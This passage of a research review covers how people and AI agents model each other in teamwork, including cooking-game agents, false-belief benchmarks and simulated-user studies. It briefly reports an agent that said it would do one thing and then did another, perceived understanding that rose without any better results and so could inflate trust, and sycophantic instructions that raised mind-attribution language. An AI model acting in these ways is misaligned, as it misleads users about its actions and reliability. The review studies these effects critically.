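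Practice helped most with Marvin, where every decision brought an immediate gain or loss tied to the object on the screen. In the trivia experiment, the feedback was a score for a whole set of questions. In the word game, players learned the target word, which helped them judge the hints but gave them little evidence of whether WordBot remembered earlier rounds. People seem to learn what the feedback is directly about. In ordinary work, feedback is often late or missing, as when a wrong refund is discovered only at the end of the month.

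Developers can also tell users what a system gets wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a system on different groups of cases and show users the results as short "behavior descriptions". If the programmer reads that her assistant fails on half of all refunds involving store credit, she can use that on her first day. The method depends on the developer testing the right groups, and a developer is unlikely to test cases specific to one company's refund rules. Bansal and colleagues suggest a scratchpad that records and summarises the errors a user has seen, which could let people cope with more complicated error patterns.

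Explanations have a weaker record. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people given the default explanations were little better than chance at spotting wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues note that an explanation may describe how a system works without showing when it will fail, and that checking one can take as long as doing the task. However, Sanchez and colleagues cite several studies in which understanding a system's inner workings improved performance and learning. Some of these date from the 1980s and 1990s and concern simple devices and text editors, whose behaviour a user can work out from the mechanism. By contrast, nobody could have predicted from WordBot's design that it would offer "plant" as a hint for Paris.

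The programmer would probably do best to read about the assistant's known limits first, then check them on tasks where she can see the result quickly. Explanations are most useful to her when they contain something she can verify, such as the name of a test the assistant reports running.

### When the system changes

An update can invalidate what people have learned about an AI system. Suppose a new version of the programmer's assistant is perfect on the tasks it used to get wrong but only 50% accurate on a different fifth of the tasks. Its overall accuracy rises from 85% to 90%. If she keeps taking over the tasks the old version got wrong, the pair's accuracy is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 85%, down from 95%. She would get 90% by accepting everything, and she can get back to 95% only by finding the tasks the new version is bad at and taking those over instead.

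Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this effect in an earlier experiment. Updating to a more accurate AI could lower the team's performance if the new version made errors where users had learned to trust the old one. They measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the programmer's example this is 0.75/0.85, or 88%, but her results with the assistant still get ten points worse because the new errors all fall on tasks that she no longer checks. The researchers recommend penalising such errors during training, even if this makes the AI somewhat less accurate.

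People can relearn, as Marvin's users did within one session, but they had clear feedback on frequent errors with a simple pattern. Suppose the assistant fails on 2% of tasks and the programmer gives it 20 tasks a week. In twelve weeks she will see about five failures if she notices them all, which may be too few to reveal a pattern before the next update. As systems improve, their users get fewer failures to learn from. An inaccurate model also does less harm when failures are rare, although a single failure can still do serious harm.

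People's models of an AI system can change even without an update to the system, as students' views of the AI teaching assistant Jill Watson did during a course. When a system is updated frequently, users' detailed knowledge of its errors will often be out of date, and these experiments give no evidence that practice alone would keep it accurate. Developers know when they change a system and can test both versions on the same cases, so they are better able to report which kinds of task the new version does worse.

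Beliefs about what a system can access should be easier to keep correct, because a developer can state the facts and announce any change. They can also matter more than beliefs about how accurate the system is. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who thinks a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which are left out of a project's shared history. If she is wrong, she may send confidential data to an outside company, and she would not have discovered her mistake by practicing judging the agent's code.

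## Experiments with agents that model their human partner

Few experiments with people have come close to varying only a software agent's model of its human partner, and most of those used simulated kitchens. Agents that adapt to their partner have often scored higher than agents that don't, but the experiment that best isolated the partner model found no gain in the team's score.

### Early experiments

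In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) had a person and a robot train by swapping jobs. The person normally placed screws and the robot drilled them, so the swap let the robot see how the person wanted the drilling done. A comparison group trained the robot by rewarding or punishing its actions. Among the 36 participants, those who had swapped jobs with the robot later worked in parallel with it more, waited less and trusted it more. Swapping jobs also showed the person how the robot would place the screws, so the experiment could not show whether the improvement came from the robot's better model of the person or the person's better model of the robot.

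Other researchers put software into the three-person drone crews that Nancy Cooke's group studies. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared ten crews with a software pilot, ten with a novice human pilot and ten with an experienced one. Crews with the software pilot did as well on the overall mission as crews with a novice, but they photographed targets less efficiently. Crews with an experienced pilot did best. Studies from the same programme found that crews combining people and software communicated less than all-human crews. This may be partly because a pilot that doesn't model what the photographer needs to know has no basis for offering that information unprompted.

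In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested agents with human partners in Overcooked, a video game in which chefs share a kitchen. An agent that trains only with copies of itself tends to develop habits that only a copy would expect. The researchers therefore recorded people playing, built a program that imitated them, and trained an agent with that program as its partner. This agent coordinated better with people than agents trained without human data did, though its advantage was smaller with people than with the imitator.

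The model in that experiment described people in general, and the agent did not revise it for the person it was playing with. An agent may not need knowledge of people to make this kind of gain. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained an agent with many artificial partners, some of them only half trained and therefore clumsy. It did better with people than one trained with a model that imitated people.

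### An agent with and without a theory-of-mind module

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reasoning about the individual partner helps. A person and an agent each control a chef in a ring-shaped kitchen and make burgers to order. A burger earns 15 to 25 points, and a missed order or a wrong dish loses 10. The chefs can block each other in the narrow aisles. The three kinds of burger share ingredients, so a chef carrying bread could be making any of them. Both players can see the whole kitchen and what the other is carrying.

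The agent combines GPT-4o mini, a small language model, with fixed rules that keep it working while the language model computes. Every 75 time steps, or six times in a 500-step game, its theory-of-mind module reads the game record and writes a short note on the person's habits and how the agent should adjust. In one published example, the note says that the person seems to work on the most urgent orders first and recommends that the agent do the same, which its rules already made it do. Without the module, the agent keeps its rules and its ability to learn from its own mistakes, so the partner model is almost the only difference between the two versions.

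Zhang and colleagues first tried both versions with a scripted partner, playing ten games with each. The average score was 136 with the module and 115.5 without it, a difference of about the points earned for one beef burger. They call this a significant improvement but report no statistical test. The standard deviations were about 26 and 30 points, so a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.12, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 12% of the time even if the module had no effect.

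The main experiment had 80 participants, 12 of whom were excluded for missing data or passive play. The remaining 68 played three games with each version of the agent, without knowing which was which. Each person belonged to one of four groups, which differed in who could send messages. People sent messages by clicking buttons, for example to say that the team needed beef, and the agent wrote messages of fewer than ten words. The table shows the average of each person's best score.

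| Who could send messages | People | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module made no significant difference. Averaged over all 68 people, scores with it were 0.2 points lower.

People nevertheless agreed more strongly that the agent with the module understood them (d = 0.336, or about a third of a standard deviation). They also agreed slightly more that they understood the agent (d = 0.177), and the agent did about two percentage points more of the work. Participants said they felt understood when the agent's actions complemented theirs, so they may have noticed a real change in its behaviour that was too small to affect the score. But the result shows that perceived understanding can rise without any gain in performance,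 which would suit a developer who wanted users to trust an agent more than its work justified.

Zhang and colleagues used the best of three scores because people improve with practice and sometimes have one very bad game. However, a partner model might help mainly by preventing bad games. If someone scored 120, 150 and 180 with one agent and 165, 170 and 180 with another, the best scores would be equal even though the second agent was clearly the better partner. Zhang and colleagues write that the module reduced failures of cooperation, a benefit that best scores could easily miss.

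Group size is a smaller problem for the result about the module than for the result about messages. All 68 people played with both versions. Even if a person's best scores with the two versions were unrelated, the margin of error on the average difference would be about eight points either way, so a gain of 20 points, like the one with the scripted partner, should have been visible. The messaging conditions divided people into groups of 16 to 18, where one player who scores 50 points above the rest raises the group's average by about three points.

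Scores were lowest with two-way messaging, about 15 points below those with no messaging. Participants said that messages added to their workload, and those who received messages found them hard to attend to while cooking. But nearly everyone who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, so sending can't have taken much time. If the difference is real, it more likely came from reading the agent's messages or having one more thing to watch.

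### Why a partner model may help with a script but not with a person

Given the weak result with the scripted partner, the module may never have helped much with anyone. If it did help, the results probably differed because people adapt, unlike scripts.

As an invented example, suppose both chefs head for the same pan. An agent without a model of its partner never gives way, and an agent with one gives way 40% of the time. With a scripted partner that never gives way, the model raises the share of clashes resolved from 0 to 40%. A person who sees the problem gives way 80% of the time, so the model can help only in the other 20% of clashes and raises the share from 80% to 88%. The same reasoning applies whenever either partner can fix a problem alone.

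Two adaptive partners can also interfere with each other. For example, if both chefs give up the pan to chop lettuce, nobody cooks the beef. A person who has learned to work around the agent's habits has to start again when the agent changes them. Klein and colleagues warned about this loss of predictability. The module rewrites its note only every 75 steps, and the person may have changed plans by then.

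People in this kitchen also had a good source of information besides messages, because they could see what the agent was carrying and where it was going. Some participants looked for regular sequences in its actions, such as whether it always did one task after another. Others looked for a division of labour and inferred, for example, that the agent was cooking beef because they themselves were chopping lettuce. Participants who made this second kind of inference had formed a second-order model without relying on messages.

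These explanations limit how far the result applies. A programmer and a coding assistant work mainly through text, and she can usually stop to read a message without harming the work. She also can't see most of what the assistant is taking into account. Messages should therefore disrupt her work less than they disrupted the cooks' and give her more information. The kitchen experiment is better evidence about robots and other agents that share a space with people in real time.

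The agent may also have been too weak to use what it inferred about its partner. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and participants noticed strategic mistakes such as serving dishes in the wrong order of urgency. Some saw the agent say it would do one thing and then do another. A stronger model might write better notes, but they would help only if the agent could use them to choose better actions.

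### Agents that update their partner model during play

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, a more recent agent that uses what it infers about its partner to choose how to respond. The researchers recorded many artificial agents playing Overcooked, trained a neural network to compress each player's behaviour into a short code, and grouped similar codes into types of strategy. TALENTS then practised with partners of every type and learned how to play with each. In a real game, it uses each type to predict the partner's next action and gives more weight to the types that predict well.

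In the simplest case, the agent updates its beliefs about its partner using Bayes' rule, as in the assistance game. Suppose a partner either prepares ingredients or serves dishes, and the agent starts with equal weights on both types. If the partner fetches ten onions in a row, and a preparer is four times as likely as a server to fetch one each time, the weight on the server falls to about one in a million. If the partner then switches to serving, the agent needs to see ten actions of the opposite kind to consider the two types equally likely again.

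People do switch between types, so after each update TALENTS takes a small share of the total weight and divides it equally among the types. With a share of 10%, the server's weight in this example never falls below 0.05, and two serving actions are enough to put it ahead. The researchers tested this step by replacing an artificial partner with a different one halfway through a game. A version of the agent without the step did not adjust to the new partner and earned less in the second half.

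In the experiment with people, 119 participants each played a four-minute round with TALENTS and with two other agents. One had trained with a similarly wide range of generated partners but did not sort them into types, and the other had trained with a fixed set of partners. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the others, and participants rated TALENTS more trustworthy and easier to work with than the agent trained with the fixed set.

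This is the best evidence so far that an agent can benefit from inferring what kind of person it is playing with. It isn't proof, because TALENTS also trained differently from the other two agents. A cleaner test would keep its training the same but have it respond to a randomly chosen type of partner. No experiment with people did this. When playing with artificial partners, TALENTS did worse in one kitchen than the agent with the fixed set of partners. That kitchen's layout splits the work clearly between the two chefs, so there is less to infer. The researchers add that TALENTS learned little there because it often trained with partners too incompetent to complete a dish.

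The kitchen affects how much a partner model can contribute. In the one Zhang and colleagues used, a good player could score without much help. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses kitchens where players who follow their own routines can't do well, and it includes teams of three.

*DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit from a theory-of-mind module. The agent's fast part is a small language model that chooses the next task. In its slow part, GPT-4o infers what the person knows, how they like to work and what they intend to do next. In the first experiment, a human player followed a fixed strategy.

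| Agent | Ring kitchen | Bottleneck kitchen | Quick kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 121 | 101 | 104 |
| Same agent without the module | 44 | 23 | 9 |
| Earlier agent by other researchers | 99 | 60 | 87 |

The drop without the module is not strong evidence for modelling the partner, because removing the module also removed most of the larger language model's reasoning. The small model may have been unable to run a kitchen alone, which would explain why the agent without the module did far worse than the earlier agent (bottom two rows). Comparing the full agent with the earlier one is more informative, and the full agent scored higher in every kitchen. However, the earlier agent was designed to take spoken or written commands, and the experiment did not allow any.

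In the second experiment, 30 people played however they liked, and the ranking of the agents was similar. Participants rated the full agent about 4 out of 5 for ability and cooperation, and the earlier agent about 3. Li and colleagues report no significance tests for either experiment. Their results weaken the idea that partner models help only with rigid partners, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from modeling the partner and how much from more reasoning about the game.

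### Varying what each side knows

Two projects at Georgia Tech studied decisions instead of cooking. One of them, Walsh (2023), *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, varied how correct the model of the task was and how complete the model of the team was. Shared models made decisions faster and more accurate overall. Performance improved when each side had a model of the other, but showed both gains and losses when only one side did. This supports the "mutual" part of mutual theory of mind more directly than the kitchen experiments, which varied only the agent's model. However, the evidence comes from a single dissertation and from decision tasks in which nobody had to coordinate movements.

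*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) focused on the human partner's awareness of the situation. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. An AI "Mission Computer" judged the same landing and showed its verdict after they had given theirs. Some participants first saw the positions of the satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry, and some also answered questions about them. Others saw only charts of the planned landing. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 90 people each time. The computer was always right in the first study and right 60% of the time in the second. Its errors in the second study occurred under a condition that participants had to discover for themselves.

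Seeing the context first improved people's judgements before and after they were given the computer's answer. It also helped them recognise the computer's errors and trust it about as much as they should. The computer's answers were fixed in advance, so it had no model of anyone. The improvement came entirely from what people knew about the situation and did not require an explanation of the algorithm.

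Srivastava and colleagues describe the benefit as better *shared situation awareness*, which they measure partly by whether the person and the computer agree. But in the second study, a person who always agreed with the computer about the landing would have been wrong 40% of the time, so the improvement in people's own judgements is the more useful result.

In *Let's Think Together!* (2022), Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues used a simulation of emergency services and varied the makeup of the team instead of the information. Members' mental models were less consistently similar in teams that mixed people and agents than in all-human teams, and people felt that they shared less understanding with agents. In another experiment by Schelble and colleagues, reviewed in *A Critique of Human-Autonomous Team Dynamics* (2023), teams of two people and an agent scored an average of 363 points and all-human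 teams 358, even though the all-human teams had slightly more similar mental models of the team.

Team members' mental models can also become more similar for a bad reason. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), groups of people solved puzzles with an AI assistant. When the assistant was robotic and unhelpful, members gave very similar answers about their team. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people had stopped treating the assistant as part of the team. These teams would have looked successful if judged only by how well the people agreed.

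### Finding a false belief within a team

An agent could also use its models of several people to notice when one of them has misunderstood something. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2023) built an agent called ToMCAT to do this. Three players search a collapsed building in Minecraft and leave numbered markers near rooms for one another. Two of them have a key in which marker 1 means "no victim here" and marker 2 means "regular victim here". The third player's key has these meanings swapped, and nobody knows that the keys differ.

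ToMCAT has to work out which player has the odd key. It tracks when a victim appears on each player's screen and which marker that player then places. If a player places marker 1 just after seeing a victim, that is evidence for the swapped key. But the player may instead be following a meaning the team has agreed on, so the agent represents the team's convention separately from each person's original belief.

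Across 52 missions, ToMCAT identified the right player 65% of the time when tested on missions it had not learned from, compared with 33% by chance. On 12 further missions, its accuracy was 41% and that of human observers was 33%. This is a difference of five correct answers against four, so it is no evidence that the agent was better than people. It mostly failed when players rarely used markers or invented their own uses for them, such as marking rubble. It also did not use what players told each other by voice, and it started with the information that exactly one player had a different key, which is not guaranteed in a real team.

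ToMCAT only observed the players, so this experiment doesn't establish whether pointing out the misunderstanding would have helped. Soares and colleagues suggest that it could intervene once it is confident, which took about 200 of a possible 900 seconds in one mission. An earlier warning gives the players more time to use it but is more likely to be wrong, and a false alarm would distract them. In *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (2021), a similar system detected 119 of 155 misunderstandings while simulated surgical teams were still at work, but it has the same problem of deciding when to interrupt.

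### The case for treating AI as a teammate

The evidence that shared mental models affect performance is more mixed in experiments with agents than in studies of human teams, where the pooled correlation is below 0.4. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee advising on military uses of AI, makes the most prominent argument for designing AI systems as teammates. It says that shared mental models often strongly affect performance, which somewhat overstates the effect even in human teams.

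The committee is more cautious about the implications for AI. It expects human-AI teams to outperform people or AI systems alone only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time. These conditions all concern what the person can do and don't require the system to model the person, although the same chapter cites a proposal that AI should learn to model others' intentions.

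The evidence fits this emphasis fairly well. Participants in the Mars experiment made better decisions because they understood the situation better, even though the computer had no model of them. Experiments with agents that do model people found anything from no gain in score to a clear gain, and the comparisons that showed clear gains also changed other things. If developers could improve only one, these experiments would support improving the user's model of the system rather than the system's model of the user.

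The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the idea of AI systems as teammates because it may lead users to expect more than a machine can deliver. He prefers terms such as "supertools", which make clear that the system serves the person's goals. The National Academies committee replies that a team is defined by interdependent work and that its members need not be equal or even human. Military teams have long included dogs, and nobody expects a search dog to look for survivors the way a person would. The committee also wants people to remain in charge.

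The reply works as a definition, but Shneiderman is worried about users, who may not share that definition. Participants in the burger kitchen experiment felt better understood by an agent that did not help them score higher. They played three games with each agent, whereas a dog handler spends months learning what the dog can smell and when it is likely to be wrong.

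## Benchmarks and simulated conversations

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers also test AI systems on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) and in conversations where a second language model plays the user. These methods let them compare many systems on the same material. Several recent studies have checked how well the results apply to work with real people, and their findings are mostly discouraging.

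### A false-belief test

Most tests of theory of mind in language models follow the pattern of a test that psychologists devised for children. In the children's test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child must then say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that the marble has moved. Anyone who keeps track of the marble but not of Sally's belief about it will say the box.

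Early results with language models led to a dispute that is now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) tested eleven models on 40 false-belief tasks and counted a task as solved only if the model also got seven variations of the story right. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children had in earlier studies. *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks* (Ullman, 2023) had already shown that small changes to a story could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one story, a bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn. When the bag was made transparent, so the popcorn was visible, the model still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. It seemed to be following the pattern of familiar test stories. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and colleagues,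 2024) found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising social blunders.

These models are now several generations old. Researchers have since written harder stories and generated new ones that models can't have memorised. They have also begun to test whether a model uses the beliefs it can report.

### Reporting a belief and acting on it

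*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, the ability to report what someone else believes, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to act on that belief appropriately. A coding assistant with only the literal kind may correctly say, if asked, that a programmer hasn't heard about a new refund rule, but not mention the rule before she writes code that breaks it.

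One benchmark has 300 tasks set in a simulated house. Nearly all involve two or three agents run by language models, and no people take part. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, but only a teammate can reach that cabinet.

Each task also specifies who needs to know what. K_A(φ) means that agent A knows the fact φ, and K_A(K_B(φ)) means that A knows that B knows it. Tasks nest these expressions up to three levels deep. The agents succeed if every object ends up in the right place and state, regardless of what the agents know. After each attempt, the researchers turn the K expressions into questions, such as what one agent thinks another believes about the fridge. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when every agent had all the private information, so most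 failures should come from how the agents handle information.

The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each model completed the task ("acts") and answered the belief questions correctly ("answers").

| Model | Standard tasks: acts | Standard tasks: answers | Hard tasks: acts | Hard tasks: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
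| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any of the hard tasks in all three of its attempts, even though the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average. The researchers conclude that models can often report what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

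This gap doesn't appear on the standard tasks, where the two averages are almost equal and only o3 and GPT-5.4 mini answered better than they acted. It appears on the hard tasks partly because the researchers generated them mainly from examples in which models had failed to act correctly, which made low scores for acting likely. The models also answered more than twice as many belief questions correctly on the hard tasks than on the standard tasks, which suggests that the questions there were easier. The scores are also rough, because the percentages correspond to only 40 of the 150 tasks in each full set, and three of the models have missing attempts that count as failures.

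The researchers' analysis of 40 failed attempts is more informative because it shows what went wrong. They attribute 37 of the failures to poor coordination of knowledge. In seven cases, an agent had a fact that its partner needed but sent it only after the partner had guessed wrongly. In eight, an agent did its part of the job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know this knew it. In four, an agent wasted scarce messages, for example by writing to a teammate it couldn't reach. A coding assistant could make all three mistakes with a programmer. None of the models tested is from the second half of 2026, so newer models may make these mistakes less often.

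### Do higher benchmark scores help users?

If theory-of-mind benchmarks measure something that matters to users, raising a model's score should make it more helpful. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested this with four existing methods for raising scores. They adapted each method so that the model reasons about its own user instead of a character in a story:

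- *foresee and reflect*, a prompt that tells the model to work out what the user is trying to achieve and might ask next;
- *perspective-taking*, a prompt that tells it to infer what the user knows, wants and may have misunderstood before it answers;
- *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it on stories about beliefs and the correct answers to questions about them;
- *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for reasoning its way to correct answers about such stories.

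The researchers applied the first three methods to GPT-4o and all four to Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. On one benchmark of nested beliefs, the first three methods raised both models' scores by 2 to 5 percentage points. On a simpler benchmark, reinforcement learning raised Llama's score from 61% to 81%, but the perspective-taking prompt seems to have lowered both models' scores slightly.

They then tested the modified models in simulated conversations. In some, a user wanted help with maths, physics or moral-reasoning questions, and the score was the accuracy of the final answers. In others, a user wanted emotional support, and the score was an average of ratings for qualities such as listening, empathy, safety and ethics. The table shows the change from the unmodified model, with an asterisk if it is statistically significant. The last column comes from a separate study with people.

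| Version | Accuracy of answers | Support, overall rating | Support, ethics rating | Share of first places from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unmodified | 83.18% | 7.37 | 6.24 | 21.9% |
| Foresee and reflect | +0.25 | +0.21* | +0.18* | 29.1% |
| Perspective-taking | −0.55 | +0.21* | +0.04 | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.23* | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 71.38% | 7.37 | 5.85 | 19.2% |
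| Foresee and reflect | −0.40 | +0.02 | −0.13 | 23.8% |
| Perspective-taking | −1.53 | +0.12* | −0.05 | 23.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.76 | −0.01 | −0.27* | 22.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.57 | +0.01 | −0.35* | 11.3% |

No method reliably made answers more accurate. Accuracy rose in some subjects and fell in others. Llama with supervised fine-tuning gained 3.7 points in college maths but lost 6.6 in physics, and only the loss was significant. Gong and colleagues also found no significant gains in writing code or editing documents, but with only 100 tasks of each kind, they could have missed a modest improvement.

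The gains in emotional support were small but more consistent, at least for GPT-4o. In a second set of support conversations, all three methods significantly raised GPT-4o's overall rating, by between 0.06 and 0.18. Llama again did best with the perspective-taking prompt. Both kinds of training lowered Llama's safety and ethics ratings in that set. Reinforcement learning, which had raised its benchmark score the most, also lowered its ethics rating the most, by 0.40.

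Better inferences about users may not explain all of GPT-4o's gains, because the foresee-and-reflect prompt also calls for extra information and a supportive tone, either of which could raise empathy ratings. The perspective-taking prompt doesn't mention tone, so the gains it produced are better evidence that thinking about the user helps.

The study with people had 100 participants. Each chose a problem they could relate to, such as a crisis at work or academic pressure, and had a three-round conversation about it. In every round, they ranked anonymous replies from the versions of one model, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best. Participants ranked the prompted versions first somewhat more often than the unmodified models, but they barely agreed with one another. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004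 for Llama, and neither figure differed significantly from chance.

Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements were too subtle for people to notice, and that people want different things from a conversation. The design may also have hidden some benefits. Because each round continued from the best reply, most participants probably had a conversation assembled from several versions, so they couldn't have noticed an advantage that builds up as one version learns more about them. The study covered only emotional support, so the evidence for maths, coding and editing comes entirely from simulated users.

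Both models date from 2024. Current models may infer more about their users without special prompts, in which case these methods would add less, or they may make better use of what they infer. The burger kitchen experiment, where a theory-of-mind module also failed to raise scores, has the same limitation. These results are good evidence that a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a more helpful system, but weaker evidence about what a current model could gain from an accurate picture of its user.

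### Building common ground with a person

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) replaced the simulated user with a person. Its test adapts an experiment that psychologists have long used with human pairs. A Helper sees a target pattern made of four pieces. A Worker has 24 similar-looking pieces and must recreate the pattern from the Helper's written instructions. Each pair solves a practice puzzle and then four more, which use the same pieces in new arrangements.

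In human pairs, the first description of a piece tends to be long. Once the partner has understood it, a short name is enough. Pairs also ask fewer questions and make fewer corrections from one puzzle to the next. When the Helper can't see the Worker's progress, pairs talk more to make up for it.

Forty people each did the task with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. In half the pairs, the Helper could see the Worker's progress. These pairs solved significantly more puzzles, as human pairs do, but much of the rest of the human pattern was missing:

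- Pairs did not solve more puzzles with practice.
- Without a shared view, they did not write more. They asked fewer clarifying questions and made fewer corrections than pairs with one.
- People and GPT-4.1 developed little shared vocabulary. People wrote "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept repeating the full description of the piece.

The chat logs help explain these results. When one person asked whether she had placed a piece correctly, GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see her progress and went on to the next instruction. Another person told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to make the same correction to that piece in the next puzzle because GPT-4.1 had lost the first correction, or at least hadn't applied it.

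People adapted to GPT-4.1 more than it adapted to them. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by identification numbers from its own software, such as "ID 18". Some people adopted these numbers as shared names for the pieces, although they then had to remember the numbers or look them up.

The study has limits, which Poelitz and colleagues partly acknowledge. They tested only one model, which is no longer current, with ten people in each combination of role and view. They did not test human pairs themselves, so they compared their results with earlier experiments, many of which used speech. A language model also labelled the questions and corrections in the chats. Even so, the effect of the shared view fits the Mars landing experiment, in which people made better decisions when they could see the situation for themselves. For a programmer, the equivalent of a shared view might be a display of the files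 the assistant has changed and the tests it has run.

The puzzle shows whether two parties coordinate, but not what either was thinking. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 25 pairs of people who worked together to copy a route from one partner's map to the other's. Participants reviewed their own actions, 2,987 across all pairs, and recorded what they had been doing, how clear the team's goal was to them and whether they thought their partner had understood.

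The researchers then tested how well six language models could predict these answers and the people's next actions. The answers were useful for predicting what people would do next, but the models had limited success in inferring them. In the sessions set aside for testing, people recorded that their partner had understood and was aligned with them for about 65% of their actions, so a program that always gave this answer would score fairly well without modelling anyone. The method also depends on people remembering what they thought, although the researchers recorded brief comments during the task to help them.

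### When the simulated person adapts too

*Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) claims to support the case for bidirectional alignment by showing that people and AI systems do better when both adapt. In its main task, an AI agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles but sees only the squares around it. Its partner sees the whole map and sends short signals, such as a direction or a number. The pair reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts when both partners adapted and 70.3% when only the AI did. The paper also reports 230% better "mutual adaptation" and a 23% improvement in robustness under unfamiliar conditions, which it presents as a gain in safety.

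The human partner was simulated by a neural network that Li and Song trained together with the AI, with some random errors to make it more like a human. Training two networks to use the same signals should help them coordinate, but it doesn't show that a person would learn the signals or want to. The figure for mutual adaptation is even less informative. The simulated human's behaviour was fixed in the comparison condition, so a measure of how far both sides adapted was almost bound to be lower there.

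The results also seem inconsistent. Li and Song tested 15 variations of their system, most with only one setting or component changed. The variations succeeded in only 3% to 16% of attempts, although the paper describes the same environment as in the main experiment. Either the system fails after almost any small change, or the two sets of figures measure different things. Li and Song don't explain the difference.

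The paper acknowledges that it used simulated humans and a simple task. It also asks how much influence over people's thinking would be acceptable, an ethical question that would matter more with real participants. The training method penalises the simulated human for moving too far from its original behaviour. Designers can set a numerical limit on this change for a network, but not for a person.

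### Who treats whom as having a mind?

A language model makes a more flexible simulated user than a small network because it can hold a conversation and play a character. Yan and colleagues ran 23,400 conversations of up to ten exchanges each. Every simulated user had the same basic description, either alone or with one of 13 added traits. They labelled messages for mind attribution in four directions.

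| Direction | Example of a message that counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| User to self | "I'm feeling optimistic!" | Present in nearly every user message, so left out of the analysis |
| User to assistant | "What do you think?" | Nine of the 13 traits raised it |
| Assistant to self | "I think that's smart" | Instructions to be sycophantic raised it by 15.2 percentage points |
| Assistant to user | "It sounds like you have a great plan already" | Instructions to be sycophantic raised it by 11.1 points |

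After attachment anxiety, the traits that most increased users' attribution of a mind to the assistant were extraversion (12.1 points) and an unmet need for social contact (10.2). Openness, a strong wish to understand things and neuroticism had smaller effects, and AI-related traits had some of the smallest. Describing the user as reserved lowered attribution by 10.1 points. Adding a neutral paragraph of the same length made almost no difference, so longer instructions alone don't explain the effects. Suspiciously, attribution rose about as much when the description said that the user had little experience with AI as when it said that the user had a lot, so the models may have been reacting to the mention of AI itself.

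The measure is broad and includes questions like "What do you think?", which people can ask out of habit. When Yan and colleagues excluded such requests for the assistant's view, the effects of attachment anxiety and extraversion fell by about half but remained significant. Software did most of the labelling, and the final check against human coders covered only 30 messages for each direction.

The choice of model to play the user had a larger effect than most of the traits. Users played by GPT-6-luna attributed a mind to the assistant in 17.8% of their messages, compared with 52.9% for users played by OSim-8B, a model trained to imitate human behaviour. The rate varied only from 32.2% to 35.4% across the models that played the assistant. The effects of the traits also depended on the user model. Attachment anxiety raised attribution by 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user but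 by 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did, and no trait had a significant effect with all four user models.

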